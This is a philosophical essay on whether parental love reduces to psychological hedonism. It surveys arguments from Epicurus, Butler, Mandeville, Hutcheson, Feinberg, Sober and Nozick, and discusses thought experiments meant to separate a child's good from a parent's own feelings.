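# Parental Love and Pleasure-Seeking: Whether Reward Can Explain Why People Care About Their Children

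## What it would mean to reduce parental love to pleasure-seeking

Parental love is a parent's lasting concern for a particular child, together with the feelings and actions that go with it. Parents sacrifice effort, money and sleep for years, and philosophers disagree about what they ultimately want in doing so. Psychological hedonists hold that people want only pleasure and freedom from pain for their own sake, and want everything else, including a child's welfare, as a means to these. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the best-known statement of this view in the 1780s, when he wrote that pain and pleasure govern mankind. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, had already attacked views of this kind in the 1720s, and the wider debate about whether people ever act from anything but self-interest goes back at least to Plato. That debate is about what actually motivates people, which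 is separate from the ethical question of whether pleasure is the only thing worth having.

Parents come up often in this debate because they seem to sacrifice so much for their children. One of the standard candidate counterexamples to the hedonist's claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* is a father who gives up pleasure so that his child will have a good start in life.

### The child who has fallen through the ice

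The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the disagreement by asking what a parent wants when she learns that her child has fallen through the ice and runs to help.

If a mother hears that her child has fallen through ice, a hedonist would explain her desire to rescue the child by her own state of mind. The news terrifies her, and she wants to end the terror and avoid the grief and guilt she would feel if the child died. She wants the child out of the water because she believes this will do both. Calling this pleasure-seeking may sound odd, since she doesn't expect to enjoy the rescue. But as Tilley (2012) points out in *Hedonism*, hedonists stretch the word "pleasure" to include the absence of pain.

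On the altruist's account, the parent runs to save her child because she wants the child to live, and she doesn't want this for the sake of anything else. She still feels terror, and relief if the rescue succeeds, but she has these feelings because she cares what happens to the child, and she isn't running in order to end the terror.

A pluralist thinks that a parent terrified for her child's life wants the child to live and also wants her own terror to end, and that neither desire depends on the other.

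All three accounts predict that she runs, is frightened while she runs and feels relief afterwards, so watching the rescue will not show which account is right. Asking her may not help much either, because according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, most versions of hedonism allow for unconscious desires for pleasure and rely mostly on them.

### Desires, and what they are about

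To state the disagreement exactly, we need to distinguish desires by why a person has them. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, calls a desire instrumental if the person has it only because they believe that satisfying it will promote the satisfaction of another desire. A desire that is not instrumental is ultimate. Promotion can be causal, as when running gets a parent to their child, or one thing can be part of another, as when someone wants to be healthy because they think health is part of happiness.

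The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* illustrates this with coffee. Someone wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, and therefore wants to go to that bar. Such a chain of desires cannot run back forever or in a circle, so the person must want some things for their own sake. In the ice example, the hedonist and the altruist agree that the parent wants to run because she wants to reach the child, and that she wants to reach the child because she wants the child to live. The altruist thinks the chain ends there, while the hedonist thinks the parent wants the child to live for the sake of her own relief.

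This suggests a test, though it is hard to carry out. A person would keep an ultimate desire even if she stopped believing that it served any other desire. Suppose the parent became convinced that the child's rescue would not make her feel any better. Her desire for the child to live was ultimate if she still had it, and instrumental if she lost it.

A parent may want her child safe partly for the child's sake and partly for her own peace of mind. Her desire still counts as ultimate under Garson's definition, because the expected peace of mind is not her only reason for having it. Garson also allows that a person can have several ultimate desires, that these can conflict, and that an instrumental desire can become an ultimate one. For example, a man might at first look after his partner's child to please his partner, and years later want the child to do well whether or not it pleases anyone.

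We also need to know whose welfare the desire concerns. A desire is self-directed if it concerns the welfare of the person who has it, and other-directed if it concerns someone else's. Some desires are both, such as a mother's desire that she and her daughter be happy living together. Some are neither, such as Garson's example of a desire that the universe go on forever. Other cases are hard to classify. If the parent at the ice wants to be the one who pulls the child out, and would be a little disappointed if a neighbour got there first, then part of what she wants is about the child and part seems to be about herself.

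With these terms, the four positions are:

- Psychological egoism: all ultimate desires are for one's own good. That good need not be pleasure. An egoist could say that the parent runs to protect her reputation, or to keep someone who will look after her when she is old.
- Psychological hedonism: the form of egoism on which the only ultimate desires are to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Garson finds it the most plausible form, since it is hard to see why anyone would want wealth or power without believing that it would feel good to have them.
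- Psychological altruism: some ultimate desires are for the welfare of others.
- Motivational pluralism: people have both self-directed and other-directed ultimate desires.

Egoism holds that all ultimate desires are self-interested, while altruism holds only that some are for other people's welfare. One parent's ultimate desire for a child's welfare would therefore be enough to make egoism false. Anyone who accepts pluralism also accepts altruism in this sense, even though a pluralist explains the ice example differently from someone who thinks the parent cares only about the child. In one stricter everyday use of the word, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* notes, a person acts altruistically only if concern for someone else is her sole motive. A mother who wants her child to live and also dreads the funeral would fail that standard, but she would still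 be a counterexample to egoism.

Egoism and altruism could both be false. Suppose the parent goes onto the ice because she wants to do her duty for its own sake. This is not a desire for her own good, and it is not obviously a desire for the child's good either.

The hedonist's claim also comes in weaker and stronger forms. Almost nobody denies that the prospect of pleasure and pain has some influence on what parents do. Reducing parental love to pleasure-seeking requires the strong claim that nothing else ultimately motivates them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports has very little support today. The strong claim must also be about the parent's own pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a looser version, on which people want pleasure for themselves and for those near and dear to them, but this doesn't reduce parental love to pleasure-seeking because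 it lets a mother want her child's happiness for its own sake.

However, hedonists and egoists do not have to claim that people are good at getting what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism notes that a person can aim at her own welfare but, through weakness of will, fail to act on that aim. A parent whose children make her miserable therefore does not by herself refute either view, because she may have expected otherwise.

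### Why acting on one's own desires does not make one an egoist

A quick argument seems to prove the egoist right. The parent ran because that was what she most wanted to do, so she acted for herself.

The argument depends on confusing who has a desire with what the desire is about. A parent acts on her own desires whether altruism or hedonism is the right account of her. The two accounts differ over whether her ultimate desire, the one her other desires serve, is about the child or about herself.

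The word "satisfaction" can lead to the same confusion. As Tilley explains, a desire is satisfied when what is desired comes about. This often produces pleasure, but it isn't itself pleasure. If the parent loses consciousness in the water and a neighbour pulls the child out alive, the parent's desire that the child live is satisfied while she feels nothing.

If acting on one's own desires were enough for egoism, egoism would be true of everybody by definition, and we would learn nothing about parents from it. It would apply equally to the parent who runs to the ice and a parent who stays indoors to keep warm, since both are doing what they want. Most people who call parental love selfish mean to make a more interesting claim.

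### What the parent aims at, what keeps the aim going, and what it evolved to do

The claim that parental love comes down to pleasure can answer at least three questions, and people switch between them without noticing. The first is what the parent ultimately wants. The second is what produced that desire and maintains it. The third is what the desire's evolutionary function is, meaning the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

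Start with function. Suppose that natural selection favoured concern for children because children whose parents pulled them out of danger lived to have children of their own. The parent at the ice need not be thinking about descendants, and almost certainly isn't. Nor does the function tell us what she does want. Selection could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's safety, or it could have given them an ultimate desire for their own comfort and arranged for a child in danger to make them very uncomfortable. Either would get her running. (Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that selection would more probably have produced the desire for the child's safety, but that takes a further argument.)

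Biologists add to the confusion by using "altruism" in a different sense. They call an organism altruistic if its behaviour lowers its own fitness, roughly the number of descendants it will have, and raises the fitness of others. Even an organism without a mind can be altruistic in this sense. A parent who rescues her child usually raises her own fitness, so she is not an altruist in the biological sense. She may still be one in the psychological sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following Sober and Wilson.

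The parent's concern may have grown over years of enjoying the child's company, and it may have needed that enjoyment to last. Garson's "reinforcement hedonism" is the general claim that ultimate desires, whatever they are about, persist only because of such a link with pleasure. Even if this is true of her, it doesn't follow that she runs to the ice in order to enjoy something. Her past pleasures explain why she has the desire, but the desire is still about the child.

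In a 2019 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz think a desire's self-serving history affects what we should call it. They classify desires by how they arise as well as by what they are about. They consider learning from reward an egoistic way to acquire a desire, because they think such learning evolved only to increase the learner's own fitness. Yet they still class an ultimate desire for another's welfare learned in this way as a kind of altruism, which they call "non-classical". They give the same label to some instrumental desires to help, which the definitions above exclude. On their scheme, the parent whose concern grew out of happy afternoons with her child is a non-classical altruist.

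The inference fails in the other direction too. Suppose the hedonist is right that the parent wants nothing for its own sake except relief from terror. The evolutionary function of that desire could still be to keep children alive, and her relief would matter to that function only because it got her onto the ice. What maintains a desire can also differ from the reason evolution favoured it. If the child is adopted, enjoyment may have strengthened the parent's concern just as it would have for a child she had borne, although rescuing this child does not pass on her genes.

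Parents may also love their children because they have put so much work into them, because the children carry on what the parents care about, or because the children give something back. Each of these could be a cause of the love or its aim. For example, care from a grown-up child might strengthen a father's love even if he did not raise the child in order to receive it.

### What "reward" can mean

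Philosophers talk about pleasure, but much of the scientific discussion is about reward, and "the parent maximises reward" can mean several quite different things.

It may mean felt pleasure, such as the relief a parent feels when the child coughs and starts to breathe. The hedonist's account of the ice depends on this sense, though philosophers disagree about what pleasure is. Some take it to be a feeling, or a way that feelings feel, and others take it to be an attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chris Heathwood holds that a person has a (non-sensory) pleasure that something is so when she both desires and believes that it is so. On this account, a parent who wants her child to live has such a pleasure as soon as she believes the child is alive. That ties pleasure very closely to getting what one wants, but it doesn't make pleasure the thing she wanted, because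 her desire that the child live came before the pleasure and is part of what the pleasure consists in.

"Reward" can also mean a signal that drives learning, a quantity in a brain or computer program that makes some behaviour more likely in future and other behaviour less likely. Such a signal need not be felt. Sea slugs learn from reward, but they may not enjoy anything. In people, too, the signal may be distinct from the feeling. Garson mentions the view that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, causes both pleasure and learning without the pleasure causing the learning. If that view is right, the parent's relief accompanies the learning that follows the rescue but does not cause it.

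Finally, "reward" may be a number that summarises preferences. Suppose the parent would most like both herself and the child to be unhurt, would next prefer the child safe and herself injured, and would least like to be safe herself while the child drowns. We can record this order by numbering the outcomes 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 99 and 0. Saying that she maximises the number then means only that she takes the highest-ranked option open to her. This description requires consistent preferences. If she preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, no numbers would fit. It does not require her to want or feel pleasure. Preferences can be numbered this way whether a parent cares only about the child or only about her own relief.

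The theory of learning agents uses numbers in a similar way. In that theory, a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and the agent's score is the total over time. The reward hypothesis is the conjecture that any goal can be described as maximizing such a score. Someone could accept it for parents without taking a view on what the parent at the ice wants for its own sake.

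## The argument that parents act for their own satisfaction

People who think parental love is selfish at bottom usually have an argument in mind, though they seldom write it out. It goes roughly like this:

1. A parent who looks after her child is acting on her own desires.
2. She feels pleasure when the child does well and pain when the child suffers.
3. So she looks after the child in order to get the pleasure and avoid the pain.

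The first premise, that parents act on their own desires, is true. But, as with the parent who runs to the ice, knowing whose desires they are doesn't show what they are about. In *Psychological Egoism* (1978), the philosopher Joel Feinberg calls the premise a tautology, so no factual claim about a parent's motives can follow from it.

The second premise is a factual claim, and it is mostly true, though people often get what they wanted and feel little, or feel let down. A mother who has worked for years to get her son into medical school may feel flat on the day he is admitted. But even if there were no exceptions, the conclusion would not follow, because what regularly accompanies an action need not be its purpose. Feinberg borrows an example from the psychologist William James. An ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but nobody infers that it makes the crossing in order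 to burn coal. Tilley gives the example of a man whose mother lectures him about going to church and brushing his teeth whenever he visits, though he doesn't visit in order to be lectured.

Foreseeing a result does not make it the motive, so the hedonist cannot complete the argument by adding that parents, unlike ocean liners, foresee the pleasure. The man in Tilley's example also foresees the lecture, but he does not act in order to get it. To reach the conclusion, the hedonist needs a further premise, that the expected pleasure moves the parent and the child's welfare would not move her without it, but this is what the argument was supposed to prove. The conclusion could still be true, but the premises fit just as well with a parent who wants her child to do well and is pleased when it happens.

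Feinberg lists four reasons why so many people find egoism obvious. The first two are the premises above, and another is self-deception. A father who says he makes his daughter practise the piano for her own good may really want to be the father of a pianist, and once we have noticed a few cases like this, we start to suspect all of them. Feinberg admits that this suspicion involves no logical mistake, but he objects that generalizing from some parents to all parents needs a great deal of evidence, and that egoists haven't produced it.

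The remaining reason is that adults teach children to behave well by rewarding and punishing them, which suggests that people only ever behave well for what they get out of it. Feinberg agrees that parents can't do without rewards and punishments, but he thinks a child who has learned to behave well only because of these will misbehave whenever she is sure she won't be caught. And a child who first behaved well for rewards may later want to behave well for its own sake.

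### Epicurus and his critics

The dispute about parents is old. The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who died around 270 BC, taught that pleasure is the goal of life, and by pleasure he meant peace of mind and freedom from bodily pain. Two of the main reports of his views on parents come from opponents who wrote some four centuries later, so we should treat them with some caution.

The Stoics held that parents love their offspring by nature, and the Epicureans denied it. In *Against Epicurus*, a chapter of his *Discourses* (1.23), the Stoic Epictetus attacks Epicurus for advising the wise man not to raise children because of the anxiety they bring. He argues that parents would feel no such anxiety if they had no natural affection for their children, just as nobody worries about a mouse crying in the house. Baker (2025), in *The Discourses of Epictetus with Running Commentary*, takes "Mouse" to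 be the name of a house slave whom Epicurus was fond of, which would make the remark a personal jibe. Epictetus concludes that Epicurus knew that once a child is born, parents cannot help loving it. He adds that even sheep and wolves do not desert their young, and that no father who sees his own child fallen on the ground and crying will follow Epicurus's advice.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that parents work out what a child is worth to them and then decide to love it. It is less effective against a hedonist. An Epicurean can agree that a father will be distressed by his child's crying whether he likes it or not, and say that this is why a man who wants peace of mind should not become a father. This advice is harsh but consistent. But the Epicurean still has to explain why the crying should distress a man who ultimately wants only his own peace of mind. Butler's argument, discussed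 below, starts from much the same puzzle.

The other opponent is the essayist Plutarch. In *De Amore Prolis* ("On Affection for Offspring"), he reports Epicurus as saying that fathers love their sons, and mothers their children, "for pay". Plutarch first replies with examples from animals. A hen runs from a dog when she is frightened for herself, but stands and fights when frightened for her chicks. A bird goes hungry to feed her nestlings. He thinks it would be shameful if animals gave this care freely while humans gave it only for something in return.

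His better arguments are about what human parents could expect to get:

- The first mothers had no law telling them to rear their children and no reason to expect gratitude. They had just been through severe pain, and the newborn was covered in blood and filth. They picked it up and kissed it anyway.
- Fathers wait too long for any return. A man who plants a vineyard in spring picks the grapes in autumn, but most fathers die before their sons amount to anything. Pericles's father never heard him address the Athenians, and Plato's father never heard him teach philosophy.
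- Rich men don't need children to support or bury them, yet they celebrate when sons are born. They even lose by it, because in Plutarch's world people hoping for a legacy paid court to rich men without heirs, and dropped them when a child arrived.

These cases make it hard to believe that parents raise children only as an investment, although a poor man's hope of support in old age could still be one of his motives. But "pay" can also mean something a parent gets immediately. *Bezinteresowność miłości rodzicielskiej* ("The Selflessness of Parental Love"), a modern Polish article that takes up Plutarch's question, counts love as self-serving if it results from material or psychological gratifications that the parent foresees. Plutarch argues well against material gratification as the motive but says little about the psychological kind. The first mother may have enjoyed kissing her baby, and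 Pericles's father may have enjoyed his son's childhood and his own hopes for him. Plutarch himself mentions the joy we have in our children but doesn't ask whether parents act for that joy.

### Mandeville on mothers

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born physician, claimed in *The Fable of the Bees*, first published in 1714, that parents act to gratify themselves. Sheridan (2007) reconstructs his argument in *Parental Affection and Self-Interest*. On this reconstruction, people act on whichever passion is strongest at the moment. Mandeville says that all passions "center in Self-Love", by which he means a desire to preserve and gratify oneself. A mother's affection is a passion, so it is also a form of self-love.

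As Sheridan reads him, Mandeville thinks mothers feel real affection, and he admires the hardships and dangers they go through for their children. He denies only that the affection is selfless, and he offers several observations in support.

Mandeville points out that a stronger passion can defeat maternal love. The same woman might kill a baby born outside marriage because she is terrified of disgrace, and later, as a wife, cherish a legitimate child. He also claims that women have no natural love for a child before it is born. Their love begins after the birth and grows "to a prodigious height" as the child starts to express its joys, sorrows and wants. He imagines a wild man living outside society who feeds and cherishes his son until the boy is stubborn, knocks him down in anger, then pities and caresses him again. In society, Mandeville thinks, pride and the fear of shame lead parents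 to care for their children when love is not enough, because other people praise a tender mother and despise a cold one.

Some of these observations are good, but they don't support Mandeville's conclusion. If a mother's fear of disgrace sometimes overrides her love for her child, we can infer that the love is weaker than the fear on that occasion, but not what the love is for. If being overridden by a selfish passion made love selfish, then by the same reasoning a mother's wish for sleep would be a form of love for her baby whenever she got up at night to comfort it.

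The growth of love after birth is just as ambiguous. A baby who smiles gives its mother more to enjoy and more to care about, since she can now see what it wants and whether it is happy. Mandeville may therefore be right about what makes a mother's love grow but wrong about what she wants once she loves her child.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that all passions centre in self-love, which is what a critic would deny. Mandeville's best support for this claim is the case of a baby about to fall into a fire. He says that anyone who saved the baby would only have obliged himself, because watching it fall would have caused him pain. This is the hedonist's account of the parent at the ice, applied to a stranger's child. Butler had an answer to this kind of case.

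### Butler's stone

Butler answered this way of thinking in 1726, in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*. He argues that we enjoy eating food but not swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. If we had no more appetite for one thing than for another, we could not enjoy it more. So anyone who feels pleasure must already want something other than pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modern version in which a person benefits from playing hockey only because she wants to play for its own sake.

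The same reasoning applies to a father who watches his daughter take her first steps. He is delighted, while a plumber working in the kitchen sees the same steps and feels very little. The obvious explanation is that the father already wanted this child to thrive, and the plumber had no particular wish about her. On Butler's view, the father's joy is therefore evidence that he cares about something besides his own joy. The second premise of the opening argument thus seems to count against its conclusion.

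Feinberg makes the same point about relief, using a story about Abraham Lincoln that may not be true. In the story, Lincoln tells a fellow passenger on a coach that all men do good from selfishness, then stops the coach to pull some piglets out of the mud while their mother squeals. Asked where the selfishness was, he says he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg replies that Lincoln could not have lost his peace of mind over the pigs unless he already cared what happened to them. Likewise, someone who didn't care at all about Mandeville's baby would feel no pain to escape from.

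The same reasoning applies to malice. A divorced father who spends his savings on a lawsuit to hurt the children's mother may enjoy winning, but only because he wanted her to be hurt. He would be better off if he cared more about his own interests. Feinberg credits Butler with first noticing that malice is unselfish in this sense, and reports that Butler regretted that people are not more selfish.

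Many philosophers have thought that this finished the matter. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, describes a popular view that Butler "killed" egoism, and adds that Sober and Wilson consider this verdict too fast. Sober's objection is that the pleasure which follows a satisfied desire is not the same thing as a desire for pleasure. Butler tells us about the first, and hedonism is a claim about the second. It helps to set out the two sequences:

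- Butler: the father wants his daughter to thrive; she thrives; he feels pleasure.
- The hedonist: the father wants pleasure and believes that he will get it if his daughter thrives; so he wants her to thrive; she thrives; he feels pleasure.

The hedonist's sequence adds an earlier step to Butler's, and that step explains where the father's desire came from. Even if Butler is right that pleasure requires a prior desire for something else, that desire could itself be a means to pleasure. Someone who is late for work wants to find his keys and is pleased when he finds them. He wouldn't have been pleased if he hadn't wanted to find them, but he wanted to find them only so that he could get to work.

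A defender of Butler will ask why the father should expect his daughter's steps to please him if he has no independent interest in her. The hedonist has a partial answer, which is that some pleasures don't seem to need a prior desire. Feinberg himself separates pleasant sensations, such as sweetness or the warmth of a bath, from the satisfaction of getting what one wants, and he thinks only the satisfaction presupposes a desire. A parent may enjoy the smell of a baby's head, or the weight of a sleeping child on his shoulder, much as people enjoy sugar. He could then come to want the child around for these sensations.

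The pleasure of seeing, smelling or touching a child is a weaker explanation when a mother hears by telephone that her son has come through an operation in another country. Her joy seems to depend on having wanted him to recover. A hedonist can insist that she finds the belief that he is well pleasant in itself, like the taste of sugar, but it would be a strange coincidence for her to enjoy that belief if she didn't care about him.

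Feinberg has a further argument against a hedonist who says that what people want is satisfaction. Satisfaction comes from fulfilling a desire, so the hedonist must say what that desire is for. If it is for satisfaction, the same question arises again, and so on without end. The hedonist can stop this regress too, by saying that people desire plenty of other things and that only their *ultimate* desire is for satisfaction. Some people live a little like this. Someone with a dull afternoon may take up a crossword to have something to finish. He then really does want to finish it, but he puts it down once it stops being fun. Butler's argument can't show whether parents would treat their children the same way, because that depends on what parents are like.

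According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butler and David Hume, who added examples such as hunger and revenge, arguably refuted the cruder claim that every desire has one's own pleasure as its only object. Hedonists should admit that a parent's wish for her child to thrive is a desire about the child. They can still say that she has this desire only because she believes it will bring her pleasure, but according to the encyclopedia, the fact that they can offer this explanation is no reason to believe it. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, counts the wish for one's children's happiness as a clear counterexample to psychological hedonism, and argues that desires about what happens after one's death are especially hard for hedonists to explain.

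### Self-defeat, simplicity and testability

Some philosophers argue that hedonism about motives must be false because people who pursue only pleasure don't get it, a problem known as the "paradox of hedonism". Feinberg gives the example of Jones, who wants only to be happy and has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people. Feinberg says Jones is bound to fail because happy people get their happiness by caring about other things. Since some people are happy, some must care about things other than their own happiness. Similarly, a father who keeps checking whether he is enjoying the bedtime story probably won't enjoy it much, so a father who does enjoy it must be interested in something else.

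The hedonist can accept nearly all of this. Perhaps the father does best if he forgets about pleasure and attends to the story and the child, and perhaps he learned to do so because it felt better. Pleasure could still be his ultimate desire even if he doesn't think about it while he reads. To refute the hedonist, Feinberg needs the stronger claim that pleasure will never come to someone who values other things only as means to it. He asserts this, but his example of Jones doesn't establish it, because Jones has no interest in other things even as means.

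One argument for egoism is that it is simpler than the alternatives. We already know that people sometimes act for pleasure, and a hedonist can describe every other case in the same way, so there seems to be no need for a second kind of motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one could equally argue that people always act to survive, or always act to look after those close to them, since we can describe every case in those terms too. A unified theory may also be a bad theory in other respects.

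Sober replies more directly that the hedonist's theory isn't clearly simpler, because it contains fewer ultimate desires but more beliefs about causes. In the example of the parent at the ice, the pluralist says that she has two ultimate desires, one for her own relief and one for her child's life. To explain why she runs, he also needs her to believe that running will get her to the child and that getting there will save the child. The hedonist gives her only the desire for relief, but he must add a third belief to those two, that saving the child will make her feel better. Without it, a person who wanted only relief would have no reason to run. The hedonist therefore needs one desire and three beliefs, while the pluralist needs two desires and two beliefs. The pluralist can allow that she has the third belief as well, but he doesn't need it to explain why she runs.

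I doubt we should choose between the theories by adding up these numbers, because desires and beliefs are different things and we have no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

 But the count does take away the egoist's claim to win on simplicity alone.

Critics also complain that egoism is untestable. Whatever a parent does, the egoist can say she was seeking some pleasure, even if only unconsciously. Feinberg says that psychologists mostly avoid such sweeping and vague claims about motives. The complaint is fair against an egoist who refuses to say which benefit the parent wants, but it doesn't show that egoism is false. It also applies to an altruist who explains every kind act by some hidden concern for others.

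More specific versions of egoism do make predictions. If a parent helps her child only to end her own distress at seeing the child suffer, she should be willing to end that distress in some other way when that is easier. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and others have run experiments on helping that they take to support altruism. As May (2011) reports, several critics reply that the results don't rule out every egoistic explanation. Both sides treat egoism as a claim that evidence could count against.

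## Choices that separate the child's good from the parent's feelings

When a parent rescues her child, she makes the child safe and also ends her own fear, so an observer can't tell from the rescue which of the two she wanted. Philosophers have therefore looked for choices in which the parent can get the better outcome for the child only by feeling worse herself.

In the 1720s the philosopher Francis Hutcheson compared benevolence and self-love to two forces acting on one body, which can push the same way or against each other. *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good*, Jonathan Bennett's 2011 modern English version of Hutcheson's treatise, gives a rule for working out the benevolence in an action. If a man would have done less good without the prospect of gain, we subtract the part he did for gain. If the action goes against his interests, we take the good he did and add the strength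 of the self-love he overcame. We can't measure either quantity, but the rule explains why we learn most about a parent's benevolence from choices that she expects to leave her worse off.

The theories make different predictions about such a choice:

- On the hedonist's theory, the parent takes whichever option she expects to feel better, counting guilt, pride and relief as well as ordinary enjoyment.
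- A parent who cares only about her child takes whichever option is better for the child.
- On the pluralist's theory, it depends on how much she cares about each, and on how much the child stands to gain and she stands to lose.

If a parent knowingly chooses a more miserable future for herself to benefit her child, hedonism is false. But if she chooses her own comfort, pluralism could still be true, since she may have wanted the child's good but wanted her own comfort more. Her expectations when she chooses are what matter, so she has to understand the options and believe they are real. The case must also rule out any hidden feeling that a hedonist could use to explain her choice, which is difficult.

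### The mother before Solomon

In the biblical First Book of Kings, two women who live in the same house each give birth to a son. One of the babies dies in the night, and both women claim the survivor. King Solomon orders his men to cut the living child in two so that each woman can have half. One woman begs Solomon to give the child to her rival instead of killing him, while the other tells Solomon to divide the boy. Solomon decides that the woman who gave up her claim is the mother.

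Her choice counts against one selfish account of maternal love, that she wants a son for the pleasure of his company and his help when she is old. She offers to give up both so that he can live.

The judgment of Solomon, in which a mother gives up her son to save his life, is not strong evidence against hedonism in general. The hedonist will say that she is choosing between two painful futures, one in which her son is dead and she knows she could have saved him, and one in which he is alive but being raised by another woman. Most mothers would surely find the first more painful, so a mother who cared only about her own feelings would also give him up. The case separates the child's good from the mother's keeping him, but not from her feelings.

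Suppose instead that Solomon will send the boy to a distant country if the mother gives him up, and she will never hear of him again. She would then grieve whether he lived or died, so her feelings would differ less between the two outcomes. But she would still know that she had saved him, and the hedonist can say that she gave him up for that comfort.

### Hutcheson's dying father

In a passage added to the third edition of his treatise on virtue, in section 2, Hutcheson imagines a choice made by someone with no future at all. God tells a good man that he is about to cease to exist, and that in his last instant he may decide whether a friend will be happy or miserable from then on. In one of several other versions, the choice is about the man's children. He will feel no pleasure or pain from whatever happens to them. Hutcheson asks whether the man would care any less about them at that moment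 than at any earlier time, and expects the reader to say no.

This is a better test than the usual stories of self-sacrifice because the father in Hutcheson's example is about to stop existing whatever he chooses, so he has no miserable future to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. An egoist can reply that the soldier is lying about his motives or deceiving himself, or that he could not have lived with himself if he had held back. Similarly, a mother who dies getting her child out of a burning house may have thought that life after the child's death would be worse than no life at all.

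A hedonist can still reply that the father may choose his children's happiness for the pleasure of his last moment, since it is more pleasant to die thinking that one's children will be happy than that they will be miserable. Hutcheson answers by comparing this pleasure to an annuity, a contract that pays its owner a sum every year. Nobody would pay as much for an annuity he expected to last a few minutes as for one he expected to last thirty years. Similarly, a father who wanted his children's happiness only for the pleasure it gave him should want it less as his death approached. Hutcheson thinks that people near death want their children's happiness as strongly as ever.

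Hutcheson is right that the hedonist should expect the desire to fade, but the father's choice doesn't show that the desire is still strong, because he gives up nothing by making it. If one option gives him a second of comfort and the other a second of dread, even the weakest wish for comfort would settle the choice.

We can test how much a father cares about his children by asking what he would give up for them. Suppose he has one hour left to live. He can spend it free of pain on morphine, or he can stay awake in pain and dictate instructions that will protect his children from a dishonest trustee. If he chose to dictate, a hedonist would find it hard to explain why. The hedonist can't easily say that he refused the morphine because worrying about the children would be worse than the pain, since morphine would dull the worry too.

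### The thriving child whom the parent believes dead

Another of Hutcheson's cases uses loss of memory instead of death. A man's friend is in great distress, and God offers either to relieve the friend or to erase all the man's memory of him while the friend goes on suffering. Both options would end the man's own pain, so if that were all he wanted, he should be as ready to forget his friend as to help him. In an earlier edition of *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, Hutcheson makes the related observation that when we are uneasy about someone, we try to change that person's situation and don't try to get rid of the painful feeling while the situation stays the same.

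This case has the same weakness as the dying father's choice. An almost entirely selfish person can help the friend because he gives up nothing by doing so. Lorenzo Buscicchi (2021) calls this kind of fault the "Freebie Problem" in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*. He raises it against arguments that compare two lives that feel exactly the same to the people living them. He thinks these arguments set up a false choice because they make one option irrational to pick.

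We can avoid this problem by considering a case in which the parent must give up her own happiness for the child's good. Suppose she must choose between a future in which her child thrives but she believes the child is dead, and a future in which her child is dead but she believes the child is thriving somewhere far away. After choosing, she will forget that she had a choice. Suppose also that the child, if alive, will have a loving home and will not miss her.

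| | The child thrives | The child dies |
|---|---|---|
| What the parent believes afterwards | Her child is dead | Her child is thriving |
| What she feels afterwards | Years of grief | Contentment |
| What she remembers of the choice | Nothing | Nothing |
| Prediction if she wants only her own pleasure | She rejects this | She chooses this |
| Prediction if she cares only about the child | She chooses this | She rejects this |
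| Prediction if she cares about both | She chooses this if she wants the child to live more than she wants to avoid the grief | She chooses this if she wants to avoid the grief more |

Because the parent won't remember her choice, the hedonist can't say that she lets the child live to avoid guilt. If she let the child die, she wouldn't know that she had anything to feel guilty about. The hedonist also can't say that she will be proud of what she did, since she will think her child is dead and won't remember making a sacrifice.

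In another of Hutcheson's examples, someone bets that a man who always tells the truth about how he feels will be happy next Tuesday. The gambler now wants the man to be happy and may even try to cheer him up, but only for the money. If the bookmaker paid the gambler by mistake while the man was miserable, the gambler would have everything he wanted. A hedonist has to say that a parent who falsely believes her child is thriving likewise has everything she ultimately wanted.

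Most parents would probably say that they would let the child live and accept the grief. That is some evidence against hedonism, but it is inconclusive. It is easy to give the noble answer to an imaginary question, and parents may not know what they would really do. They may not know why they would do it either, since ultimate motives may be subconscious, as *Egoism, Empathy, & Self* points out.

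### Who would enter the experience machine?

The philosopher Robert Nozick raises the same issue about a person's whole life in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a device that can give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, believing that it is all really happening. Nozick thinks we would have reasons to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

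Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue about what makes a life good for the person living it, but it also bears on whether people want only pleasure. If someone turns down a life that she expects to feel better, she seems to want something besides feeling good. The machine could give a parent the experience of watching her children grow up happy while her real children grow up without her. She might refuse because they need her. This sense of duty is the reason that matters most in a debate about parental love, though it is a distraction in a debate about the good life, since it may stop her from choosing what would be best for herself.

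According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, several studies suggest that most people who read Nozick's story don't want to plug in. But some refuse because they worry about how their lives would feel, which is a reason a hedonist can accept. In Dan Weijers's 2014 study of the 1974 version, 9% of the participants who refused said something like coming out every two years would be depressing. Nozick's 1989 version avoids this problem by having people choose once for their whole lives.

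A more serious objection is that people tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now stay or leave for their real lives. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they insist on living in the real world, they should want to leave. But many of De Brigard's participants wanted to stay, especially when he told them that their real life was in a prison. So at least some people who turn down Nozick's machine may care more about keeping the life they know than about whether it is real.

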